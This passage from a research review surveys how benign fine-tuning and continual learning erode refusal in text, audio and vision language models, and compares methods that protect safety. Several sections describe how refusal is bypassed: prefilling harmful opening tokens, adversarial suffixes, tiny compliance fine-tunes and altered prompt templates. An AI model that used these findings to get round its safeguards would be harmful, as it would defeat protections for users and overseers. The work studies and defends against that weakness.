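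Judge models produced all these rates, and nobody checked a sample of their labels by hand, so part of the rise could come from a change in the judge's error rates. Results from a second judge, WildGuard, make it unlikely that this explains the whole rise. WildGuard labelled answers to 60 different harmful requests as refusals or not. By its labels, unprotected training lowered the share refused from 97% to 64% in Llama and from 72% to 15% in Mistral. By the first judge's labels, there were also large rises on three other sets of harmful requests, ranging in Llama from 11.6 points on AdvBench to 24.5 points on the harmful part of OR-Bench.

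The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and learned only three tasks. Results might differ for longer task sequences or much larger models. Because the requests were fixed, they also don't show how well any of the models would resist someone who kept changing the wording.

### Audio models trained on harmless speech

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) looked for the same loss of refusal in models that take spoken input. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on harmless questions and answers. They froze the audio encoders and trained only LoRA weights in the backbone, so any change in the answers had to come from those weights.

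The researchers grouped the training data by closeness to harmful requests, and also trained on random samples for comparison. They then tested the models with spoken versions of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from a second set, which they call SafetyBench. To find out whether the models had simply become worse at everything, they gave one trained version of each model spoken reasoning questions from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks:

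| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 59.5% → 60.2% | 0.19% → 30.09% | 3.4% → 24.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 63.7% → 58.4% | 4.62% → 65.58% | 14.2% → 17.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.5% → 48.5% | 7.69% → 24.42% | 11.7% → 21.4% |

The contrast is clearest in Qwen2.5-Omni, which fulfilled one of the 520 AdvBench requests before training and almost a third afterwards, while its reasoning accuracy rose by 0.7 points. A developer who checked only the reasoning score would have missed the drop in refusals.

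For Kimi-Audio, the paper compares a 5.3-point loss in reasoning with a 53.5-point rise in harmful compliance, but the two figures come from models trained on different datasets. The model tested on reasoning was trained on multiple-choice questions, and its harmful compliance rose by 61.0 points, so the contrast is larger than the paper reports.

The evidence that the other two models kept their general ability is weaker than the averages suggest. Each reasoning question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Audio Flamingo 3 started at 52.5%, so it had almost no measured reasoning ability to lose. Kimi-Audio started 13.7 points above guessing and lost 5.3 of them. On one of the four parts, puzzles about who is telling the truth, it fell from 68.0% to 51.6%. Audio Flamingo 3 lost 11.6 points on a part about following directions.

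Even for Qwen2.5-Omni, the test can't rule out a small loss. The scores are consistent with 250 questions in each part, or 1,000 in all, which gives an interval for the change of about −3.6 to +5.0 points. The reasoning test also doesn't show how well the models learned the spoken questions they trained on, because it measures an ability outside the training data.

Roh and colleagues did not report over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the audio models also became more willing to answer difficult harmless requests, as Llama did.

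### Conditions in which refusal held or improved

The versions that took the reasoning test had all trained on selected data and were among those with large rises in harmful compliance. Random samples are a better guide to an ordinary update. The table gives the AdvBench results after training on random parts of one dataset of spoken factual questions:

| Model | Before training | A quarter of the data | Half | Three quarters |
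|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |

Harmful compliance rose in eight of the nine cases, so the loss of refusal did not require selected data. But it usually rose much less than with the selected examples, and Kimi-Audio's fell slightly when the model trained on half the data. Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 2.9% to 32.7% when the sample grew, but the paper gives one result for each condition and no error bars, so some of that difference could be variation between training runs.

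The choice of dataset could matter more than the amount of data. After training on two other sets of harmless speech, Qwen2.5-Omni complied with only 1.2% to 1.5% of harmful requests on AdvBench. The same dataset could also affect models differently. Audio Flamingo 3's compliance rate fell slightly after training on the multiple-choice questions that had badly weakened Kimi-Audio.

Data far from harmful requests also gave mixed results. Audio Flamingo 3 became safer in all 12 comparisons and Kimi-Audio in seven, but Qwen2.5-Omni still got worse in 11. Roh and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni's very low starting rate was fragile under any further training.

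Roh and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 on answers with written reasoning was less damaging. Harmful compliance rose by less than 1 point on AdvBench and fell in both models on SafetyBench. In one example, Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply with a request, then reversed itself during its reasoning. The researchers think such self-correction explains the result, but they did not test this separately.

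Training on recordings and training on transcripts of the same words could have opposite effects on safety. Audio Flamingo 3's harmful-compliance rate on AdvBench rose from 7.7% to 20.2% after training on one set of recordings, but fell to 2.1% after training on their transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe in both cases, with a rate of 9.4% after the recordings and 16.4% after the transcripts. Safety tests on a text version of an update therefore can't replace tests on the audio version.

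Background noise in the training recordings also changed the outcome. The highest rate in the study was 87.1%, for a version of Kimi-Audio. When the researchers mixed café noise into that version's training recordings, the rate was 1.0%, below the starting level, and with traffic noise it was 18.5%. They call this experiment exploratory, and it covers one model, but it shows that the size of the loss can depend heavily on details a developer might not think to report.

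Several features of the study limit how far its figures apply. A single speech synthesiser produced all the harmful requests, so the results could partly reflect the sound of that voice, and natural voices might give different rates. All three models use encoders from the Whisper family, and an automated classifier labelled every answer.

### Refusal restored by an instruction

Roh and colleagues also tested whether a short instruction could restore refusal after training. They took the three versions that had taken the reasoning test and added a system prompt telling the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests:

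| Model | AdvBench, without → with instruction | SafetyBench, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.1% → 0.6% | 24.9% → 5.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 65.6% → 0.0% | 17.8% → 0.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.4% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.9% |

The models could still refuse when explicitly told to, so training had not removed the ability altogether. Qwen2.5-Omni recovered only partly on SafetyBench, where its rate remained above the starting model's 3.4%.

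The comparison with the starting models is also uneven, because the paper gives no results for them with the same instruction, which might have made them refuse even more often. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the trained models had become too cautious. Shayegani and colleagues found that a safety instruction can make a vision-language model too cautious, so a developer who relies on such an instruction should measure over-refusal with it in place.

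### A sequence of image tasks

In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) directly tested what happens to refusal when a multimodal model learns several tasks in turn. The study of six task orders used text models, and the audio study trained each model for one round on one dataset, so neither shows this.

In one experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B was given safety training and then fine-tuned on six image tasks: questions about driving scenes, ImageNet classification, photo captions, questions about stock charts, science questions and reading text in pictures. After the last task, its average harmful-compliance rate on three safety sets had risen from 2.9% to 42.6%. Backward transfer was −25.6, so it had also forgotten much of what it learned on the earlier tasks. The experiment shows that a model can lose both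 refusal and task performance over a sequence of multimodal tasks, but it isn't a case of refusal being lost while the forgetting score stayed low.

The average also combines very different results. The rate rose from 0.2% to 76.9% on the set that pairs harmless pictures with harmful instructions, but ended at about 25% on the other two. Two of the three sets come from VLGuard, a collection that also supplied part of the safety training data, so the starting model may have refused these requests more reliably than unfamiliar ones.

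The measure may overstate how much harmful help the final model gave, because it counts every answer that is not a safe response, whether or not it fulfills the request. In the paper, one example prompt is a question about what weaknesses in a person's daily routine someone could exploit. The fine-tuned model answers that the person's quickest escape route is to run out of the house. The model no longer refuses, but its answer would be of little use to anyone planning harm.

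Wang, Che and colleagues also tested Model Tailor, an existing method for reducing forgetting. With it, backward transfer improved to −10.3 and the harmful-compliance rate fell to 28.3%, which was still about ten times the starting level.

A different task order came closer to combining low forgetting with lost refusal. When the science questions came first and the stock charts last, Model Tailor's backward transfer was only −3.2, while its harmful-compliance rate was 49.7%. The low forgetting partly reflects weaker learning. The tasks' average score right after their own training stages, calculated from the final scores, was about 81 with Model Tailor and 95 with ordinary sequential training. The paper doesn't say which training data this experiment used. Some of its other experiments deliberately included 0.1% harmful examples, which raised Model Tailor's harmful-compliance rate from 28.3%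 to 40.5% in the main task order. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that harmless multimodal training can preserve the tasks while weakening refusal.

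## Whether methods that reduce forgetting also protect safety

A method can reduce forgetting of earlier tasks while the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. Losing refusal is also a kind of forgetting, because the model learns to refuse in one round of training and can lose the habit in a later one. But most of these methods aim to preserve performance on earlier tasks, not refusal.

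### Safety as the first task in the sequence

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting and try to stop it with existing methods for reducing forgetting. They imagine a company offering a fine-tuning service that first trains a model to be safe, then trains it further on data that a customer uploads. In continual fine-tuning terms, safety training is task 1 and training on the customer's data is task 2.

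For the safety training they gave LLaMA2-7B 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless look-alikes. They then trained LoRA weights on school mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews or Python code, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods:

- DER stores some harmful requests with the safe model's logits, and trains the model to reproduce those logits.
- Refresh Learning replays stored requests and refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update.
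- A-GEM compares the task's gradient g with the gradient s on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, it replaces g with g − (g·s/‖s‖²)·s, which removes the conflicting part.
- EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety.
- LwF keeps the model's internal vectors on the customer's data close to those of the safe model, and uses no safety examples.
- MagMax merges the weights after training. For each weight it keeps whichever round's change from the base model was larger.

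The table gives the harmful-compliance rate, averaged over three sets of requests, and the score on the customer's task:

| Method | Mathematics: harmful compliance | Score | Sentiment: harmful compliance | Score | Code: harmful compliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.2% | 87.3 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
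| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 1.6% | 95.4 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 2.2% | 90.4 | 9.3% | 14.6 |

The three methods that store safety examples kept harmful compliance below 2% on every task. They usually lowered task scores only slightly, although Refresh Learning lost 8 points on sentiment. EWC did much worse on mathematics and more than halved the score on code.

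So methods that reduce forgetting can protect refusal when researchers use them for that purpose. The experiment can't show whether a method that preserves performance on ordinary tasks also preserves refusal, because safety is the only earlier task it includes.

Alssum and colleagues also measured over-refusal in a harder version of the experiment, in which a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the ordinarily fine-tuned model also fulfilled 77% to 87% of harmful requests, so its low refusal rate is not a sign of better judgment. The researchers compare the methods with each other and not with the starting model, so it is unclear whether DER made the model more cautious or only kept the caution it already had. DER needed few stored safety examples, since harmful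 compliance on mathematics was 2.3% with 250 examples and 3.5% with 50.

LwF is harder to explain. It had low rates of both errors, with over-refusal of at most 3%, although it never used a safety example. Perhaps holding the internal vectors steady on the customer's data also limits how far the weights move in general. That would fit its result on Mistral-7B, where it scored 36.6 in mathematics and ordinary fine-tuning scored 49.8. The protection was also fragile. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, LwF's harmful-compliance rate jumped to 55.6%, while DER's stayed at 3.5%. (LwF's rates with no harmful data and with a tenth are identical on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.)

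### Forgetting and refusal in the same models

Researchers need to measure forgetting and loss of safety in the same experiment to find out whether they rise and fall together. Bach and colleagues did this while testing a method that changes which examples the model trains on.

The method computes the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the weights. It first discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the fifth of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. In an audit of one dataset, the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens. Many asked for a category or a short fact, which a chat model would normally answer at greater length. Training on such examples moved the model's outputs back towards those of the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to refuse.

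The researchers trained three text models on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table sets the forgetting measure for the tasks after the first beside the harmful-compliance rate on AdvBench, which they averaged over all four stages:

| Training | Qwen3-4B: forgetting | Harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: forgetting | Harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B: forgetting | Harmful compliance |
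|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.5 | 16.6% | 1.7 | 36.7% | −0.2 | 44.2% |
| Random samples | 19.8 | 11.8% | −0.4 | 31.1% | −0.8 | 31.9% |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model's outputs | 15.5 | 17.8% | 2.8 | 33.5% | 1.1 | 43.6% |
| O-LoRA | 12.4 | 6.8% | 11.4 | 16.5% | −4.5 | 23.3% |
| Gradient-based selection | 4.3 | 6.0% | 1.8 | 10.2% | 1.7 | 18.3% |

O-LoRA is a method against forgetting that trains each task in directions of weight space that don't overlap with those of earlier tasks.

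On Qwen3, selection reduced both losses. Most of the improvement in forgetting came from mathematics, where the score fell from 76.6 to 40.4 after the later tasks with ordinary training, but only from 69.9 to 61.8 with selection. The model trained with selection learned less mathematics at first, scoring about 7 points lower, but finished about 21 points higher.

The other two models forgot almost nothing even without selection, yet selection still cut their harmful compliance by more than half. On Llama, the forgetting measure got slightly worse. The two scores moved in opposite directions most clearly with O-LoRA on Qwen2.5, where forgetting rose from 1.7 to 11.4 points while harmful compliance fell from 36.7% to 16.5%.

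Comparisons between models also give no support for inferring safety from a forgetting score. After ordinary training, Qwen3 forgot the most and fulfilled the fewest harmful requests, while Llama forgot nothing and fulfilled the most. Three models are too few to establish that models that forget more are generally safer, but they do show that low forgetting doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests.

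Bach and colleagues argue that high-gradient examples cause both forgetting and the loss of safety through the same mechanism: large updates overwrite task skills and also pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They may be right about the cause, but the two scores need not move together. A task and a refusal can depend on different weights, so an update that damages one may leave the other intact.

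The harmful-compliance rates also varied widely, for example 18.3 ± 17.3% for Llama with selection. The researchers attribute the large spreads to differences between stages. Task order also affected the results, and in two other orders selection kept Llama's rate at about 1%. The researchers report no over-refusal rate for any method.

### A sequence of specialist domains

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. They compared methods that protect earlier tasks with methods that protect safety, and averaged the results over five seeds. Their own method has four parts:

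1. Using 500 safety examples, it finds the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safe answers.
2. During training it removes most of the part of each update that lies along those directions.
3. It penalises changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples.
4. After each domain it tests refusal on 200 harmful requests, and trains briefly on the safety examples again if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value.

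These are some of the results after all three domains:

| Method | Protects | Safety score | Average domain score | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA | Nothing | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | Earlier domains | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| EWC | Earlier domains | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| 10% safety examples in the data | Safety | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
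| SafeAnchor | Safety | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

With ordinary training, general knowledge fell by 1.3 points and the safety score by 47.8. EWC recovered only 8.5 points of the safety loss, and O-LoRA only 5.1. Mixing in safety examples recovered 21.2 points. SafeAnchor recovered 41.6, and its domain score was only 1.3 points below that of ordinary training. The pattern was similar on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

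Only a third of the safety score measures refusal. The rest measures truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and freedom from social bias (BBQ). The three parts add up to 274 points for the starting model and 131 after ordinary training. Refusal is worth at most 100 points, so at least 43 of the 143 lost points must have come from truthfulness and bias.

The starting score of 91.4 is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, a model would need at least 74% on TruthfulQA to reach that average. Bach and colleagues report between 38% and 50% for their fine-tuned models, which are newer, although there is more than one way to score the test.

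In a separate experiment that measured refusal more directly, Guo, Wu and Yiu gave models harmful requests with suffixes that an automated search had chosen to defeat refusal. The model trained with SafeAnchor still refused 78.4% of these requests, compared with 31.2% for the model trained with ordinary LoRA. But they didn't use any of their eight benchmarks to measure over-refusal, so the SafeAnchor model may also refuse more harmless requests.

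### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning in several studies, which makes it a plausible way to protect safety as well. The table gives results from Chen and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the gain on the target task, and the second is the average drop on the other tasks, with negative values meaning improvement:

| Target task | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement |
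|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting. Weaker learning explains at most part of this, because reinforcement learning had the larger gain in three of the six comparisons.

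The average drop includes two safety sets but can still hide a loss of refusal. If it were taken over five other tasks, including the two safety sets, it would be zero if both safety scores fell by 6 points and the other three scores rose by 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that their findings could help developers preserve safety behaviour, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but these averages do not test it.

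They trace the benefit to the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers that its current version has just written. Removing the penalty for diverging from the starting model made little difference to forgetting in most of their comparisons, and models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also forgot little. Supervised fine-tuning caused mild or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data. Training on answers that the starting model had written only once did not achieve this.

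The researchers offered an explanation based on a simulation. They represented the probabilities of the model's possible answers as a curve with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised training took probability away from the old peak to cover the new answers. Reinforcement learning mostly shifted the new peak and left the old one in place, but it also began to cause forgetting when the new answers were far from anything the model already produced.

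### How much depends on training settings

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim et al., 2025) attributes much of the loss of safety to poor training settings. If that is right, a developer could avoid much of the loss by choosing better settings, without any special method.

Some evidence suggests that the learning rate affects both forgetting and safety. Li and colleagues found that a lower learning rate prevented most of the loss on general tests in vision-language models. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two defences based on extra training data, SafeInstr and BEA, work well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers increase rapidly outside it. Testing such a defence at a single learning rate could therefore make it look much better or worse than it is.

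Other results suggest that good settings are not enough to protect safety. Qi and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise in Llama-2-7B-Chat even with the recommended learning rate and batch size, though this doesn't refute the claim that good settings are enough, because the recommended ones may not be the safest. When Bach and colleagues limited the size of each update on Qwen2.5, the best limit lowered harmful compliance only from 36.7% to 31.2%, compared with 10.2% for gradient-based selection. Gentler settings can also reduce learning. In Chen and colleagues' supervised runs, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same score on the target task even with more passes through the data.

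*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the updates that improve a task conflict with those that preserve safety. This is a reason to expect some loss of safety at any setting, because a smaller step would do less damage but still move the model in a harmful direction.

The evidence is too thin to say how much of the loss is avoidable. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers have generally not explored how the learning rate and the optimiser affect safety. Even the effect of longer training is uncertain. Fraser and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that harmful answers decreased slightly between one and five passes through the training data, and Lyu and colleagues, who found a general increase.

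### What a method keeps in place

What each method preserves helps explain the results. Replay preserves the behaviour in the replayed examples. A penalty or a restriction on updates preserves whatever the developer computed it from. In the SafeAnchor comparison, EWC protected weights that mattered for medicine and law, so there was little reason to expect it to protect refusal.

This rule has exceptions, because all the model's abilities share the same weights. Gradient-based selection and LwF both reduced harmful compliance without safety data, but such side benefits are unreliable. LwF nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but the output penalty that Bach and colleagues tested barely changed it, although both methods tie the model to its starting version without using safety examples. O-LoRA more than halved harmful compliance in Qwen2.5 but recovered only about a tenth of the lost safety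 score in the SafeAnchor comparison.

The choice of reference model also matters, because keeping a model close to an unsafe starting model preserves the unsafe behaviour. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used distillation on Mistral, it went on fulfilling almost half of the harmful requests. SafeAnchor's refusal test has the same weakness. If a starting model refuses 48% of harmful requests, the test triggers no correction until its refusal rate falls below 45.6%.

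SafeAnchor's output penalty uses a different reference, the model from just before training on the current domain. Any safety lost in one domain therefore becomes part of the reference for the next. This may be one reason the safety score kept falling by about 2 points per domain, to 81.6 after five domains.

Even a method that targets safety directly can leave some requests unprotected, because an average safety loss can stay low while the model becomes much less safe on a few kinds of request. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that developers should limit how often safety gets worse on individual examples, instead of adding an average safety loss to the training objective. It reports fewer such regressions with its method than with standard ways of combining the safety loss with the fine-tuning loss.

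### Images and sound

All the comparisons above used text models, and Bach and colleagues leave vision-language models to future work. The closest test with images is the six-task sequence of Wang, Che and colleagues. Model Tailor reduced forgetting and harmful compliance in that test, but most of the damage to safety remained.

Multimodal models also have more kinds of input and output for a method to cover. Gulati and Raval note that images can bypass safety mechanisms that a model learned mainly from text, so replaying typed harmful requests may do little for requests that include a picture. The form of the answer matters too. Shayegani and colleagues used safety examples answered in words, and these did not protect refusal in grounding form.

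For audio, researchers have studied replay and refusal separately. Hsiao and colleagues tested replay during speech training but did not measure refusal. Roh and colleagues measured refusal, but only after a single round of training. Neither study shows whether replay that preserves answers to typed questions would also preserve refusal of spoken requests.

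## Telling erased abilities from suppressed ones

A test score records the answers a model gave, not what it could do with a different prompt or a little more training, so a forgetting score can be too high or too low. An ability is erased if training has overwritten the information it depends on. It is suppressed if that information is still in the weights but the model no longer uses it on the test prompts.

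Changes in answer format are a common cause of inflated forgetting scores, as with the science questions in CoIN. More lenient marking can correct for this, but it doesn't help when a model gets sums wrong because it no longer writes out its working.

A model can have a low forgetting score because it still shows a behaviour in the test, even though a small change to the prompt or settings would now suppress that behaviour.

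### Rewording the prompt

The easiest test is to prompt for the old ability in a form unlike the new training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha et al.) suggests that a fine-tuned model may still be able to do an old task but infer the wrong task from the prompt. If so, a different prompt should bring the ability back. Two results described earlier fit this idea. Qwen2.5-Coder seemed to have forgotten much less when its prompts included worked examples, and three audio models refused most harmful requests again when a system prompt told them to.

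The developer also has to try the new prompt on the starting model, because it may help both models. Suppose the starting model scores 80 with the old prompt and 85 with a new one that adds worked examples, while the updated model scores 40 and 75. The loss is 40 points with the old prompt but only 10 with the new one, so most of the original loss was suppression. If the new prompt doesn't help the updated model, the ability could still be there, since another prompt might work.

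Changing the prompt can also cause a loss without any training. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested three chat models as released. With an incomplete prompt template, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

### Retraining the model briefly

If an ability comes back after very little training, the model probably hadn't lost it. This check works only if the questions used for retraining can't teach the model the answers to the test questions.

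Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) met this condition in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by inventing the facts. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 made-up people. They then trained it to answer questions about those people (task 0), and later about 20,000 new people (task 1).

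Accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of task 1. To find out what the model still knew, the researchers trained copies saved at different points, each for a single pass on half of the task 0 questions, and tested them on the other half. A copy that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of task 1 scored 96%. Without retraining, that last copy scored about 20%, even on an easier measure that checks only the first token of the answer.

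Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply the knowledge to a task. This sum is only a loose description, since the model had nearly all the facts and still failed most questions.

Several methods for reducing forgetting did little to prevent this loss. Exact-match accuracy on task 0 ended at 11.2% with ordinary training and 13.5% with the best EWC setting. Freezing the lowest layers raised it to 44.2%, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 76.9%.

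Some abilities are erased, however. The small English and Spanish model that Marek and colleagues trained close to its capacity could improve its Spanish only by losing English. They cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so their 6-million-parameter model would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Once new information has replaced the old, rewording the prompt can't recover what was lost, and retraining has to teach it again by displacing something else. The risk is greatest for small models trained on very large amounts of text, which developers build because they are cheap to run.

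### Reading the ability from internal activations

A linear probe tests whether a network still contains the information an ability needs. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations (internal vectors) for examples of the old task, and trains a simple classifier to predict the right answers from those activations.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, applied probes to image classifiers. One network learned 100 classes in ten tasks. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe still reached 64.8% on that task. The researchers note that shuffling a network's internal features would destroy no information but would still ruin its answers, because the final layer would no longer match the features.

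Using the probe instead of final accuracy also changed which networks appeared to forget less. A network four times as wide had almost the same final accuracy on the first task (21.2%), but its probe reached 70.5%.

A high probe score doesn't prove that a network remembers a task, because its features can be useful for a task it never learned. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained a network on 19 small image tasks and measured how much of the gain from each task it later lost. Even by the probe measure, it lost nearly all of the gain from each task except the first few.

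To explain the exception, they trained more networks on the same sequence with one task left out. After training, a probe on these networks could do the missing task almost as well as a probe on the network that had trained on it. The information that survived from the early tasks could therefore also be learned from the other tasks.

A developer who uses a probe should compare it with one trained on a model that never learned the task. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that forgetting in internal features is not yet a well-established concept and that researchers measure it in various ways. Ordinary accuracy can't replace these measures, because *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (2022) finds that higher average accuracy on past tasks is neither necessary nor sufficient for better internal features.

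### Repairing the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, try to undo the damage without any training data. They subtract the starting model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves the change that training made:

Δ = W(fine-tuned) − W(start)

They then use singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into directions, each with a strength. They assume that the strong directions encode the new task and that the weak ones are mostly noise from training. For a square matrix, they discard every direction weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength. They then add the remaining directions to the starting weights to get the repaired model.

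They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested all 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 results, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its school mathematics score from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 88% of that loss, which implies a score of about 82%. On average, it recovered 81% of the loss across the 30 results that fell, and the models kept 97% of their scores on the fine-tuning tasks.

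So the models could have learned the new tasks without most of the damage. The results are weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models still had the lost abilities, because the repair uses the starting model's weights. Fully restoring those weights would recover every ability, including any that training had erased.

The repair used no safety data, but it usually moved refusal back towards its starting level. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests refused by six of the models:

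| Model and training task | Before training | After training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, common-sense puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, questions about Wikipedia | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen, medical questions | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama, common-sense puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama, questions about Wikipedia | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

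In the second row, training had also made Qwen too cautious. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair brought it down to 4.0%. The third row is less encouraging, because the repaired model refused fewer harmful requests than either earlier version. Qwen's starting scores range from 95% to 97% even though the model is the same each time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

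### Why refusal is easy to suppress

Refusal can disappear and return after very little training. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey every instruction, and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the rate rose to about 99%. Ten examples seem unlikely to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so the first round of training may have suppressed that ability rather than erased it. But the 99% covers only harmful requests, and the retrained model might refuse harmless ones too.

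Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An answer that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but that rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

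When the first five tokens of its answer were taken from a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. The researchers think this is because people who write training examples refuse from the first word, so the model is never trained to refuse partway through an answer.

If the opening tokens matter this much, protecting them during fine-tuning should protect refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this on three harmless datasets, with a penalty that held the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the starting model's and only weakly restricted later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-compliance rate was 1.5% before training:

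| Training data | Task score before | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, openings protected | Harmful compliance, ordinary training | Harmful compliance, openings protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 3.3% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence for the explanation, because a penalty aimed mainly at five tokens prevented most of the loss. It doesn't show that every update damages refusal, since Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's harmful-compliance rate rose only from 1.8% to at most 2.9% after ordinary training on the same data.

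More recent work supports this. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that the probability of a model opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but reports a design that spreads its effect over a stage in which the model assesses the request before answering. Qi, Panda and colleagues also made refusal more robust by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which lowered the 42.1% to 2.8%. Shallow refusal therefore results from how developers train models, and they can change it.

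*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) extends the explanation to forgetting in general. It proposes that new training disturbs the first tokens of an answer but leaves the knowledge intact, which is why such losses are easy to reverse. This is plausible for answer formats, where the first token often decides whether the answer is scored as correct, but it can't explain losses in a model that has run out of capacity.

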